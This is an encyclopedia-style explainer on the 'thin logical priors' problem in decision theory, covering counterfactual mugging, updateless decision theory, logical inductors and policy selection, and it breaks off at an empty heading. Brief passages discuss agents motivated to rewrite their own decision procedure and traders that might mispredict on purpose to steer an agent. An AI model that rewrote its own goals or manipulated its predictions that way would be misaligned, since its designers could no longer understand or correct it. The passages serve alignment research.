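# The Thin Logical Priors Problem

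## Why would an agent want beliefs that do not absorb new mathematical facts?

The thin logical priors problem is an open problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it sees any evidence. The problem is to find a prior over mathematical facts that does not absorb further facts as the agent thinks longer, yet lets the agent use whatever it works out. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posed it in *Open problem: thin logical priors*, a post on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. The post, which also appears on the discussion site LessWrong, is dated 11 January 2017 (LessWrong, 2017), and MIRI's February newsletter listed it among the forum's new posts (MIRI, 2017). Benson-Tilsen credits Jessica Taylor, a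 colleague at MIRI, with the name and with an earlier, crisper form of the idea, and adds that people seem to have been discussing such ideas for some time.

### Counterfactual mugging

An agent usually does better if it updates, which means revising its probabilities based on what it observes. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which updating loses money. Omega, an honest being that can predict what other agents decide, has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this only after the toss, and it will never meet Omega again.

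To someone who does not yet know how the coin fell, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent has seen tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing, because the agent can no longer win the heads prize. The agent still values money as much as before and has made no reasoning error, so the only change is that it has learned how the coin fell.

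An agent that knew of the game in advance would therefore want to commit itself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party, under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega. Refusing on tails then costs $1,000, while paying costs $100, so even an agent that updates on the coin toss will pay. Before the toss, the contract is worth up to $4,950 to the agent, which is the difference in expected value between paying and refusing. In Nesov's story the agent has no chance to sign such a contract, so its decision procedure has to lead it to pay without one.

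Readers of the post disputed whether the agent should pay. One objection was that another being, which the thread called No-mega, might reward exactly those agents that would refuse Omega, so a commitment to pay would forfeit $10,000. If the agent meets No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, the expected gain is $4,950(1 − *p*) for a payer and $10,000*p* for a refuser, so paying is better while *p* is below about 0.33. Nesov's story stipulates that the agent has met Omega, so the objection does not apply to the original case. But it shows that the value of a commitment depends on the prior, so an agent that intends to keep a commitment has to keep the probabilities that made it look good.

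In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses how to act using a prior that it never revises. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defines a policy as a map from observations to actions, and calls a decision theory updateless if the agent picks its policy before it updates on what it observes. Such an agent ranks whole policies by its prior, picks the best one, and does what that policy prescribes for its situation. It can still respond to what it observes, because a policy can include instructions such as "carry an umbrella if it rains". In counterfactual mugging, the best policy includes "pay on tails", so the agent pays. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, recommends refusing. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, evidential decision theory, which treats the action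 as evidence, also recommends refusing.

Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason to prefer choosing by policy. An agent that selects policies can imitate one that conditions on its observations whenever that is best, but the reverse is not always possible. They also give an example that doesn't involve a coin. A blackmailer who can predict an agent's behaviour will release a computer virus only if sure that the agent will pay $100 million to stop it. If not stopped, the virus would cost the agent at least $150 million. An agent that decides after seeing the virus will pay, because that is the smaller loss, so the blackmailer releases it. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the blackmailer doesn't release the virus.

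### A changing caring measure

Benson-Tilsen starts from Nesov's game, played with a quantum coin, and treats the agent before the toss (A1) and the same agent after it has seen the result (A2) as two agents. If A2 updates, it will refuse to pay on tails, so A1, which still gives heads a probability of one half, gains by binding or rewriting A2. Benson-Tilsen attributes this conflict to A1 and A2 having different goals.

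To see why, take the sum by which A1 compares policies. For each world *w* that it thinks possible, it multiplies the probability of that world by the value of what the policy π achieves there, and adds up the results:

V(π) = Σ P(*w*) · U(π, *w*)

The probabilities P(*w*) work as exchange rates between worlds. With heads and tails at one half each, A1 will give up a dollar in the tails world for anything over a dollar in the heads world. Benson-Tilsen calls such a set of weights a caring measure. Once A2 has seen tails and updated, its weight on the heads world is zero, so it won't give up a cent in the tails world for any prize in the heads world. The two can disagree even if the weight stays above zero. An agent that gives heads probability *q* gains from paying as long as 10,000*q* is more than 100(1 − *q*), which holds when *q* is above 1/101, or just under one per cent. Evidence that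 lowers *q* from one half to below that threshold is enough to make A2 refuse a payment that A1 wants it to make.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that A2's beliefs can be separated from its values clearly enough to say that it has only learned which world is real and still likes money as much as ever. An agent's observations always leave several worlds open, so it has to trade off its influence in one against its influence in another. How it does so depends on a prior that the evidence does not dictate, usually one that favours simpler worlds. The formula also allows some freedom in what to call belief and what to call value. If we halve the probability of a world and double every utility in it, the agent will choose exactly as before, because its choices depend only on the product of the two. A shift in the weights therefore changes what the agent works towards, whether we call it a change in belief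 or in value. Benson-Tilsen claims only that belief and value are not "obviously" separable.

If the diagnosis is right, a fixed prior solves the problem. Suppose A2 chooses its policy using A1's prior. That prior ranks "pay on tails" first, so A2 pays, and A1 no longer has this motive for interfering. A2 still sees the coin, and its policy still takes the coin as an input. Only the weights A2 uses to judge policies stay the same after the observation.

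Benson-Tilsen calls a decision theory reflectively stable if an agent that uses it would largely choose to keep using it when it could rewrite itself to use another. This matters for safety because an agent with a reason to rewrite itself has acquired a goal that its designers never gave it. Benson-Tilsen regards stability as the most basic way to prevent such goals, and as "arguably necessary in some form" for a safe agent. Soares and Fallenstein add that tests cannot cover every situation a very capable system will meet, so its designers need a theory of why it decides well, and that theory is of little use once the system replaces its decision procedure.

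### Uncertainty about mathematics

Agents also learn by calculating, which standard probability theory does not model. It gives every theorem probability 1 from the outset, so an agent that followed it exactly would know every digit of π without computing any. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses the 10^100th digit as an example. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit is a settled mathematical fact. They would do this even though it was still an open problem in 2016 whether π is normal in base 10, which would imply that all ten digits appear equally often in the long run. Uncertainty about what a computation outputs or whether a sentence has a proof is called logical uncertainty. More computing time would remove it, but more data about the world would not.

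For a long time nobody had a good account of what makes such probabilities reasonable. Benson-Tilsen's post takes for granted the account in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). *Logical Induction* models beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share, worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day *n* the market sets a price for each share, and anyone may buy or sell at that price. The price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day.

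A deductive process and a set of traders act on the market. The deductive process reveals more and more proved theorems over time. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the work, compares it to a community of mathematicians and programmers whose proofs the reasoner is waiting for. A trader is a program that looks at prices and places orders, and its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues call the sequence of prices a logical inductor if no such trader, starting from a limited stake, can make unlimited profits against it. They also give an algorithm for computing one. Each day it runs a growing list of traders on limited budgets and searches for prices at which their combined orders would earn almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

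The ban on unlimited profits makes the prices sensible. Suppose a program always outputs an even number, but takes so long to run that proofs of its individual outputs arrive years late. A trader that finds the pattern will buy a share in "the output is even" for each input and collect $1 whenever a proof arrives. If the market kept selling those shares at 50 cents, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the prices have to rise towards $1 before the proofs arrive. Where no efficient trader can find a pattern, as seems to be the case for remote digits of π, the prices settle at the frequency of each outcome, which is about 10 cents for each possible value of a digit.

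The price of any one sentence also becomes more accurate the longer the algorithm runs. Early on, no trader has had time to compute the digit in question, and "the digit is even" trades at about 50 cents. Much later, some traders have worked out the digit, and their buying or selling moves the price close to $1 or $0. MIRI describes the algorithm as computable but inefficient, and nobody proposed running it for practical use. It served as a precise model of a reasoner that gets better at mathematics by thinking.

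### The mugging with a logical coin

Nesov's original post hints that the thought experiment does not need a coin. A postscript asks the reader to assume that the coin was deterministic and would have landed tails in nearly every branch of the quantum multiverse. The 0.5 in the calculation then measures only the agent's ignorance, so ignorance of a digit of π should work as well as ignorance of a coin toss. Four months later, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) discussed where the 0.5 comes from, and a post called "Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty" followed that September.

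Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the parity of a digit of π that the agent has not yet computed. If the digit is odd, Omega will ask for $100. If it is even, Omega will pay $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. Before computing the digit, the agent values the paying policy at $4,950, as with the coin. It then computes the digit and finds that it is odd. The world in which Omega pays $10,000 is therefore logically impossible, not just unreal, because it requires a false statement of arithmetic to be true. An agent that updates on the result gives that world no weight and keeps its $100.

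A long run of games makes it less strange to pay for the sake of a prize in an impossible world, which may look stranger than paying for one in a world that might have been. Suppose Omega plays 1,000 rounds, each with a different digit, and half of the digits are even. An agent that pays whenever Omega asks receives 500 × $10,000 and pays 500 × $100, for a gain of $4.95 million. An agent that works out each digit and then refuses gets nothing, because Omega foresees every refusal. Before the first round, both agents would choose to be the one that pays.

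Benson-Tilsen's argument carries over to mathematics, with the results of computations taking the place of observations. Limited computing time makes the agent uncertain about mathematics, just as limited data make it uncertain about the world. Its caring measure must therefore put some weight on worlds that are in fact contradictory, because it cannot yet tell which ones they are. When the agent learns the result of a computation and updates, the weight shifts, and as Benson-Tilsen puts it, "the ignorant agent has different goals than the knowing agent". The same instability therefore arises without a coin toss or any other event in the outside world. A reply in the discussion under the post calls this an apparent paradox, because one would like to think of an agent's caring measure as fixed, yet the agent has to learn logical facts.

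An agent that makes decisions using the market prices of its own logical inductor can face this conflict. On day 10, a share in "the digit is even" costs 50 cents, and the agent favours paying. Later, traders compute the digit, find that it is odd, and sell the share. Once the price drops below 1/101 of a dollar, the agent switches to refusing. If the day-10 agent could foresee this, it would spend up to $4,950 to stop its later self from acting on the later prices, even though those prices are better by every ordinary standard.

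The agent could keep its prior about the ordinary coin because the result of the toss came as a separate observation, which it could leave out of the beliefs it uses to rank policies. The parity of the digit enters the prices as the market runs, so the agent never gets a chance to decline the update. It could stop the market on day 10 and judge every policy by those prices forever, but prices that early reflect hardly any mathematics, and the agent needs mathematics to predict what most of its policies would do.

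## What does the thin prior problem ask for?

Benson-Tilsen wants a prior that an agent can feasibly compute and keep, yet is rich enough to tell good policies from bad ones, including policies that call for further computation. The narrow problem is to define a computable prior over logical facts or counterfactuals that holds only a fixed stock of logical facts but still gives sensible answers about what each choice would lead to. More broadly, any computable model of the world would do if an agent could use it without creating conflict between its better-informed and worse-informed versions.

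### The four conditions

Benson-Tilsen lists four desired properties of the prior: it should be updateless, encode the consequences of policies, be able to learn from computations, and be thin rather than small.

The updateless condition requires that a prior not incorporate more logical facts as the agent calculates it more precisely. A computer can usually only approximate a probability, and it reduces the error by running longer. By Benson-Tilsen's definition, a prior incorporates a fact when it starts to penalise worlds for violating it. Suppose an agent first works out that its prior gives "the digit is even" a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and later narrows this to between 0.499 and 0.501. This is harmless because it is a better estimate of the same number. But suppose the agent at first knows only that the probability lies between 0 and 1, and treats it as one half. If the estimate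 then falls to 0.001 as the computer works out the digit, the prior has incorporated the digit, and the agent's early and late versions will disagree about paying Omega. A prior can therefore fail the condition even if it is a single fixed function, because the agent only ever has approximations to it.

The agent is still allowed to condition on a result as a separate, explicit step, and its prior can include facts from the outset. If an agent's prior contains the first million digits of π, the agent will refuse to pay when Omega uses the 500th digit and that digit is odd. Benson-Tilsen accepts this because the instability comes from learning new facts, and no earlier version of this agent gave any weight to the digit being even. A weaker version of the condition requires only that the prior be "updateless enough", which one might judge by whether the resulting agent is reflectively stable.

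The prior also has to contain some information about what each policy leads to, because the agent uses it to rank policies. In counterfactual mugging, it must connect the agent's policy with Omega's prediction, or the agent will see no reason to pay. This is harder when the policy is a program. The value of "run this chess engine and play its move" depends on computations nobody has run yet, so the prior must include a reasonable estimate of how well the engine plays. Running the engine is the obvious way to get that estimate, but the updateless condition restricts this kind of thinking.

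To learn from computations, the agent must be able to benefit from any amount of further computing without changing the weights it uses to judge policies. Suppose Omega's game comes with a side bet that pays $10 for correctly naming the digit's parity. Under a prior that gives each parity a probability of one half, the best policy is to compute the digit, name its parity, and pay Omega if it is odd. The expected value of this policy is 0.5 × $10,010 + 0.5 × (−$100 + $10) = $4,960. The agent uses the digit to win the bet, but still pays Omega when the digit is odd because the policy of paying earns $10,000 if the digit is even.

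### Thin, not small

The last condition excludes an easy answer, which Benson-Tilsen calls a small prior. An agent could compute a finite state of belief once, use it to decide which computations to run next, use their results to decide what to do after that, and so on. Benson-Tilsen thinks that Paul Christiano suggested something like this. Christiano had earlier written an algorithm for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, which MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced.

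Roughly the same idea is called "Son of X", where X is a decision theory and Son of X is the program that an agent following X would choose as its replacement. For example, an agent that follows causal decision theory might hear about Omega's game in advance. If Omega will base its prediction on whatever program the agent is running at the time of the toss, the agent gains by rewriting itself into a program that pays, and that program is Son of causal decision theory.

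An agent of this kind is probably stable, but only in what Benson-Tilsen calls a somewhat trivial sense, because its first state fixed all its later decisions. Its designers can say only that "the agent does whatever was considered optimal at that one point in time". To predict what it will do, they have to work out which program the agent would choose in its first state, and they may understand that program much less well than the decision theory they began with.

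In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give a short proof that shows how little this sort of stability requires. They consider an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once, and assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it produces. For every policy that involves rewriting the agent's code, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewrite, so rewriting is never strictly better. They call the result "not very satisfying" because the agent makes a single decision and never has to trust a later one. They want a proof for an agent that cannot foresee its later choices and has to trust them on more general grounds.

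Uncertainty about mathematics makes such trust harder to achieve. In Scott Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), an agent uncertain only about the outside world hands control to a simple policy that it understands and that its later versions can follow without thinking. An agent that keeps learning mathematics has to hand control instead to a more powerful agent that it does not understand.

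A thin prior would be more useful to designers because the agent would have the same beliefs throughout and people could study them. Benson-Tilsen does not object to size in itself, and would accept a small prior that contained enough knowledge for the agent to learn from later computations, as long as people understood it well enough for alignment.

### What kind of object is it?

The simplest form Benson-Tilsen considers is a probability distribution on 2^ω, the set of infinite sequences of bits. The set of all such distributions is written Δ(2^ω). If we number the sentences of a formal language, the *n*th bit can represent the *n*th sentence, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each sequence then describes a world by assigning a truth value to every sentence, and a sentence's probability is the total probability of the sequences that make it true.

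So far, nothing prevents a sequence from making a sentence and its negation both true. Demski notes in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) that a general-purpose prior on bit sequences gives some probability to a sentence's negation even after being updated on that sentence, because nothing in the prior marks the bits as standing for sentences. Benson-Tilsen therefore suggests that one may want to allow only propositionally consistent worlds, which obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

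One may also want the time it takes to calculate P(*o*), where *o* is a finite list of results of computations, to be some reasonable function of the length of the list. This restriction does much to make the prior updateless. "The 10^100th digit of π is even" is short, so the agent must be able to calculate its probability quickly, long before any known method could produce the digit.

A more general option is a map from sets of computation results to distributions, Obs → Δ(2^ω). P[*o*](φ) is then the agent's best guess at whether φ holds in the counterfactual world where computations come out as *o* specifies. One way to get such a map is to start with a single distribution and condition on the results. Adding a further result ψ then gives

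P[*o* ∪ {ψ}](φ) = P[*o*](φ ∧ ψ) / P[*o*](ψ)

where φ ∧ ψ means that both sentences are true. Conversely, if a map always satisfies this equation, it contains nothing more than a single distribution. To see this, start from the empty list ∅, and add first ψ₁ and then ψ₂. After two uses of the equation, P[∅](ψ₁) appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves

P[{ψ₁, ψ₂}](φ) = P[∅](φ ∧ ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂) / P[∅](ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂)

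The same steps work for any finite list whose results have positive probability together, so P[∅] determines the rest of the map.

Causal counterfactuals can violate the equation. Suppose one program computes a distant digit of π and outputs its parity, and a second program copies that output. Before anyone runs them, each has a probability of one half of outputting "odd", and they are certain to agree. Conditioning on the copier outputting "odd" raises the original's probability of "odd" to 1. A causal counterfactual in which the copier outputs "odd" changes only the copier and what depends on it, so the original's probability stays at one half. The equation requires 1, and conditioning cannot give one half under any distribution in which the programs are certain to agree.

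Whether an agent should reason causally in such a case depends on which links it should cut. Omega's prediction and the agent's choice are also two computations that agree, and an agent that cuts the link between them will refuse to pay. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein tried to define counterfactuals with logically impossible premises, using graphical models in one attempt and proof search in the other. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* assumes a notion of logical counterfactual and uses it to build a substitute for updatelessness. Benson-Tilsen also mentions a finer division of facts into background facts the agent knows, those it supposes for the sake of a counterfactual, and those it leaves open.

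Finally, one could replace Δ(2^ω) with Act → Δ(2^ω), which supplies a separate distribution for each action the agent might take. This avoids a problem with conditioning on one's own action. If the agent is certain that it will pay, refusing has probability zero, so conditional probabilities given refusal are undefined. An updateless agent also wants to condition on taking a certain action in response to an observation, without updating on the observation itself. It is not obvious what that conditional should look like, a problem Garrabrant takes up in *Conditioning on Conditionals* (2017). With a distribution for each action, the agent no longer has to derive these probabilities by conditioning, but whoever designs the prior has to supply them.

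### The comparison with maximum entropy

In classical probability theory, the maximum entropy prior is the distribution that fits the available information about where the truth lies and is otherwise as spread out as possible. Entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, measures the spread. If all we know about a die is that it landed on an even number, the maximum entropy prior gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of one third each. Benson-Tilsen asks for the counterpart in mathematics, a belief state that includes all the computation results an agent has and adds no "logical information" of its own. The question "how can you meta-think without doing any actual thinking?" is part of the problem's philosophical appeal for Benson-Tilsen.

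The classical method does not transfer directly because it treats every theorem as known from the start, as standard probability theory does. A version for bounded reasoners has to specify which consequences count as given. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, by Jeremy Hahn, describes one possibility that Christiano proposed at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Hahn describes a mathematician who keeps only some sentences in mind, and whose beliefs need to respect only the proofs that can be written out using those sentences. Among the beliefs that meet this requirement, Christiano proposed choosing the ones that maximise an entropy-like sum in which shorter sentences count for more. This is a problem for a thin prior because, when the mathematician adds sentences, new proofs become available and the beliefs start to penalise worlds that violate the conclusions of those proofs.

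The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, later took up a related default in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. When people know nothing specific about how two quantities are correlated, they tend to estimate the average of the product as the product of the averages. Such estimates are often successful, but ARC describes the reasoning behind them as "completely informal".

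### Two extreme candidates

Benson-Tilsen does not test the four conditions on simple priors. The verdicts that follow are inferences from the conditions, not published results.

One candidate treats every sentence as an independent fair coin. It takes almost no time to compute and never incorporates a fact. But updating on some computations doesn't change its probabilities for others, so after a million even outputs from a program, the next still has a one-half chance of being even. In the game with the digit, Omega's prediction is independent of the agent's policy under this prior, so Omega has an even chance of predicting payment whatever the agent does. The agent refuses because refusing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $2,500 and paying is worth $50 less.

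The opposite extreme is a prior that gives probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and 0 to every sentence that arithmetic refutes. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) explains why no computer can calculate it. If a computer could, we could write a program that takes any sentence, computes its probability to within a quarter, and answers "yes" if the result is above one half. This program would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can do that. Even if an agent somehow had this prior, it would already be certain of the parity of every digit, so being updateless would never lead it to pay for the sake of a world in which an odd digit was even.

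Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* approximates a prior of this second kind. A random process draws sentences one at a time, with shorter ones more likely, and discards any that contradict those it has already kept. A sentence's probability is the chance that the process eventually keeps it. Since no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent, Demski's algorithm searches for contradictions for a limited time and raises the limit with every sample. As the limit rises, it rules out more impossible worlds, so the agent's probabilities shift merely because it has computed for longer, which violates the updateless condition.

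### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, found a prior that comes closer, although Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) presents it as the solution to a different problem. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* had shown that a "troll" can manipulate a Bayesian reasoner even while proving only true theorems to it. Suppose the reasoner is unsure of a sentence *x*. Because its prior is computable, it gives some theorem *y* a probability of at most one half on the assumption that *x* is true. The troll proves to it that "*x* implies *y*", which holds because *y* is a theorem. This eliminates the worlds where *x* is true and *y* is false, and cuts the odds of *x* by at least half. Ten such proofs can take even odds to less than one in a thousand, and a similar trick raises them again.

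Eisenstat keeps the random sequence of sentences but requires only propositional consistency, which a computer can always check in finite time. Eisenstat also treats the sequence as the order in which proofs arrive. When the *n*th proof arrives, the reasoner conditions on the proved sentence being the *n*th in the sequence, not just on its being true. Let μ(φ) be the probability of drawing φ in a single unrestricted draw. Until something settles φ, it could always be the next sentence, so whatever order the proofs arrive in, its probability stays at or above μ(φ) and, by the same argument for its negation, at or below 1 − μ(¬φ). *An Untrollable Mathematician* also shows that the probabilities converge, and that the limit depends on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees proofs of but not on their order.

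This prior does well on the updateless condition. Anyone can calculate it to any desired accuracy, and the calculation checks only for propositional consistency. The rules for "and", "or" and "not" do not determine the parity of a digit of π, so the parity affects the agent's probabilities only if the agent conditions on it, and an updateless agent can skip that step when it ranks policies. Propositional logic itself is an exception, because the prior gives every tautology probability 1, but finding out whether a very long formula is a tautology can take a great deal of computing. If Omega used such a formula as its coin, the agent's estimate could change as it computed, and the agent might stop paying. Since Benson-Tilsen would consider requiring propositional consistency anyway, the prior may still count as updateless enough. It is also thin in the intended sense, because one short definition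 fixes the agent's beliefs and people can analyse that definition.

The prior can learn from computations by conditioning, and its beliefs become fully coherent if it eventually receives proofs of all theorems. Before then it may learn poorly. Hahn reports an objection that Christiano raised to Demski's earlier prior. Suppose the reasoner learns that exactly 90 per cent of some 10^100 otherwise unrelated statements are true. It will still give a probability of about one half to any of them with a short enough description, because the random process tends to reach short sentences first and assigns them truth values as if by fair coin tosses, well before the 90 per cent figure constrains the result. Eisenstat's version also draws sentences at random, so it probably has the same weakness.

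Working out the consequences of policies is a bigger obstacle. Propositional logic does not connect "this program pays" with "Omega's program predicts payment", so the prior on its own gives the agent little reason to pay. Designers could build in theorems about how programs behave, as Benson-Tilsen allows. They would need enough theorems to evaluate policies without settling the facts that the agent should stay updateless about. Neither Demski nor Benson-Tilsen gives a rule for choosing them. *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) still calls logical induction the gold standard for logical uncertainty. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski wrote that early beliefs would ideally reflect all the possibilities in later updates, so that a policy chosen by them reacts appropriately to later computations, but that nothing like this had yet been found.

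## Can a logical inductor serve as a thin prior?

Logical induction was researchers' best account of mathematical uncertainty, so it was the obvious place to look for a thin prior. But an ordinary logical inductor's deductive process reveals theorems from the start, so an agent has no earlier beliefs to go back to. Its early prices are also not guaranteed to behave like probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine that on day 17 a share in "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and a share in ψ alone costs 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second, as the definition of conditional probability requires, gives φ a probability of 1,200 per cent given ψ.

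### Universal inductors

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant described a variant without these drawbacks, the universal inductor, hoping to build a logically updateless decision theory on it. A universal inductor is a sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, … of probability distributions on infinite strings of bits. For any *n* and any finite string, a program must be able to calculate the probability under Pₙ that an infinite string begins with that finite string. If each bit stands for a basic sentence of some language, the resulting probabilities must form a logical inductor whose deductive process never outputs a theorem. Conditional probabilities therefore make sense from the first day.

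Mathematics enters a universal inductor only through conditioning. To get beliefs about arithmetic, we let the bits stand for sentences of arithmetic and condition Pₙ on the theorems that a deductive process has listed by day *n*. The result is a logical inductor for arithmetic. Conditioning the same inductor on the theorems of set theory gives a logical inductor for set theory, which is why it is called universal. Garrabrant and colleagues had already proved a similar result, that ordinary inductors remain logical inductors when conditioned on further sentences.

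This looked promising because an agent can stay updateless about a coin toss by leaving the result out of the beliefs it uses to rank policies. A universal inductor conditions on theorems just as it would on the result of a toss, so it seemed that an agent could leave them out too.

Garrabrant tried to build such an agent and reported that the attempt failed. One part of the agent produces a list of logical facts. The other part picks a policy, which says whether to output 0 or 1 for each list that might arrive. Since every bit string describes a whole world, including the policy that the agent picks in it, the agent can sort worlds by policy. It rates each policy π by the average utility of the worlds in which it picks π:

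V(π) = E[Uₙ(W) | the agent picks π in W], with W drawn from Pₙ

It then applies the best policy to the list it actually has. The list plays no part in the ranking.

To pay Omega when the coin is a digit of π, the agent has to give real weight to worlds where that digit is different. A powerful universal inductor gives them hardly any, even if nobody has conditioned it on arithmetic. A short program can generate the binary digits of π. A program that changes one digit also has to specify its position, which takes about 332 bits for an arbitrary position among the first 10^100. Under a prior that halves a string's weight for every extra bit of program, the altered string gets about 2^−332 of the weight of the true one. So once a string has started out like π, the inductor favours the true values for later digits.

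Garrabrant thought that universal inductors model uncertainty about which theory holds, whereas the agent needs uncertainty about what computations output. Arithmetic and set theory agree on every digit of π, so being unsure which of them to use creates no uncertainty about a digit. The two kinds of uncertainty also differ in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the sentence's price converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1. The price of a claim about a particular digit of π always converges to $0 or $1.

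### How the digit gets in

Benson-Tilsen uses the 10^100th binary digit of π to show that a universal inductor takes in facts over time. Let PA_k be the first *k* statements of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, with *k* large enough (perhaps 1,000) to define π, exponentiation and the numbers involved. Without these statements, "the digit is 0" would be a bit with no meaning attached. Then, roughly,

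P₁₀(the digit is 0 | PA_k) ≈ 1/2

P₁₀^₁₀₀(the digit is 0 | PA_k) ≈ 0 or 1, whichever is correct

where the second line refers to stage 10^100. The condition is the same in both lines, so the change cannot come from conditioning. An agent that judges policies by these probabilities can therefore favour paying Omega at stage 10 and refuse at stage 10^100.

Traders cause the change. By day 10^100, some of them have had time to compute the digit. Suppose it is 1. Such a trader can sell contracts on "the digit is 0, given PA_k", which are void unless the axioms hold. It loses nothing on void contracts and keeps the buyer's money on the rest, so it makes a profit as long as the price is noticeably above zero. The market has to lower the price to prevent unlimited profits. The price therefore falls even though the deductive process has revealed nothing about π and nobody has conditioned on the digit.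 The updateless condition forbids this kind of change.

Knowledge of the digit is also hard to remove once a logical inductor has it. A designer might want to know what the probabilities at a late stage would have been if the digit had been 0. The natural method is to condition on "the digit is 0", but by then this has a probability close to zero, so the answer is a ratio of two tiny numbers. Traders who know the digit have little reason to keep the ratio sensible, since they can win or lose money on a conditional contract only if its condition comes true.

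Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how such prices can be badly wrong. An agent can take either $5 or $10, and a trader with most of the market's money bets that taking the $10 would leave the agent with nothing. The agent believes the prices and takes the $5. The contracts on taking the $10 are then void, so the trader keeps its money and can make the same bet in the next round.

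Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantees about a logical inductor's answers to questions with impossible premises, though they expect the answers to be reasonable if the premise takes a long time to disprove. For example, in 1993 a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, ordinary logic allows any conclusion from that premise. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's post thought that the traders' hidden updates were a problem even apart from decision theory, because a trader with its own goals might predict badly on purpose to influence the agent.

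The other obstacle in Garrabrant's post involves a random bit *b* that the agent knows but a much more powerful predictor does not. The agent takes either 5 or 10 units of utility. If *b* is 1, it also receives a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would take the 5 if *b* were 0. The best policy is to take the 10 when *b* is 1 and the 5 when *b* is 0, which gives up 5 units half the time and wins the reward the other half. An agent that decides by a logical inductor's current prices almost always takes the 10, because it gains nothing from the prediction when *b* is 0, and when *b* is 1 it can't control what it would have done if *b* were 0. A Bayesian agent could choose its policy using the prior it held before learning *b*. Garrabrant writes that logical inductors have no such prior to return to, and that universal inductors "do not work for this purpose".

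### Letting an early stage choose the policy

An agent can use an early stage of the inductor that never contained a given digit, even if nobody can remove that digit from a late stage. Demski sketched this idea in *Predictable Exploration* (2017) as "a hackish version of logical updatelessness" and developed it that December in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*.

To make decision number *n*, the agent first runs a logical inductor for only *f*(*n*) days, where *f* grows much more slowly than *n*. The agent has a list of policies, each a program that takes the market's prices on day *n* and returns an action. It uses the prices on day *f*(*n*) to estimate the expected utility of adopting each policy, and picks the policy with the highest estimate. Then it runs the market on to day *n*, feeds the prices to that policy, and takes the action it returns. If *f*(*n*) were the base-2 logarithm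 of *n*, for example, the agent would use the prices on day 20 to choose a policy for decision number *n* when *n* is about a million.

Two further details make the estimates reliable in the long run. Occasionally the agent adopts a policy that the early market could not have predicted, which gives traders evidence about policies the agent would otherwise never try. The list of policies also grows with *n*, so that the best policy eventually appears on it. It must not grow too fast, because an agent that picks the highest of many rough estimates tends to pick one that is too high. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can profit by betting that all the top policies are overrated, and its bets correct the prices.

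Policy selection handles the mugging with a logical coin as long as the market cannot yet compute the digit on day *f*(*n*). The agent then uses the prices from that day to choose a policy of paying, and follows it even when the prices on day *n* show that the digit is odd.

It also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to also take a second box, which always holds $100. The predictor has less computing time than the agent and can run the market only to day *g*(*n*), well before day *n*. The agent can therefore work out whether the closed box is full before it chooses. Taking both boxes earns it $100 more either way, so an agent that decides by the prices of day *n* takes both. The predictor learns to expect this and leaves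 the closed box empty.

If *f*(*n*) is well below *g*(*n*), the predictor has time to reproduce the agent's choice of policy, and what it puts in the box depends on that choice. The agent therefore does best to adopt a policy of taking only the closed box, and it gets the million. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* doubts that an agent that decides by searching for proofs could adopt this policy. Such an agent would have to decide early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, yet late enough to have checked that the predictor is reliable, and probably no time meets both conditions. A logical inductor can learn to trust a stronger reasoner without such a check, so there is likely to be a time when it trusts the predictor and the predictor can still predict it.

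The method appears to fail on *Troll Bridge*, in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it only as an experiment. Demski argues, using ideas mainly from Eisenstat, that for any *f* that keeps growing, the agent will eventually find a proof that crossing is bad and stop crossing. However, *Passing Troll Bridge* describes a modified inductor that seems to get across.

### How early is early enough?

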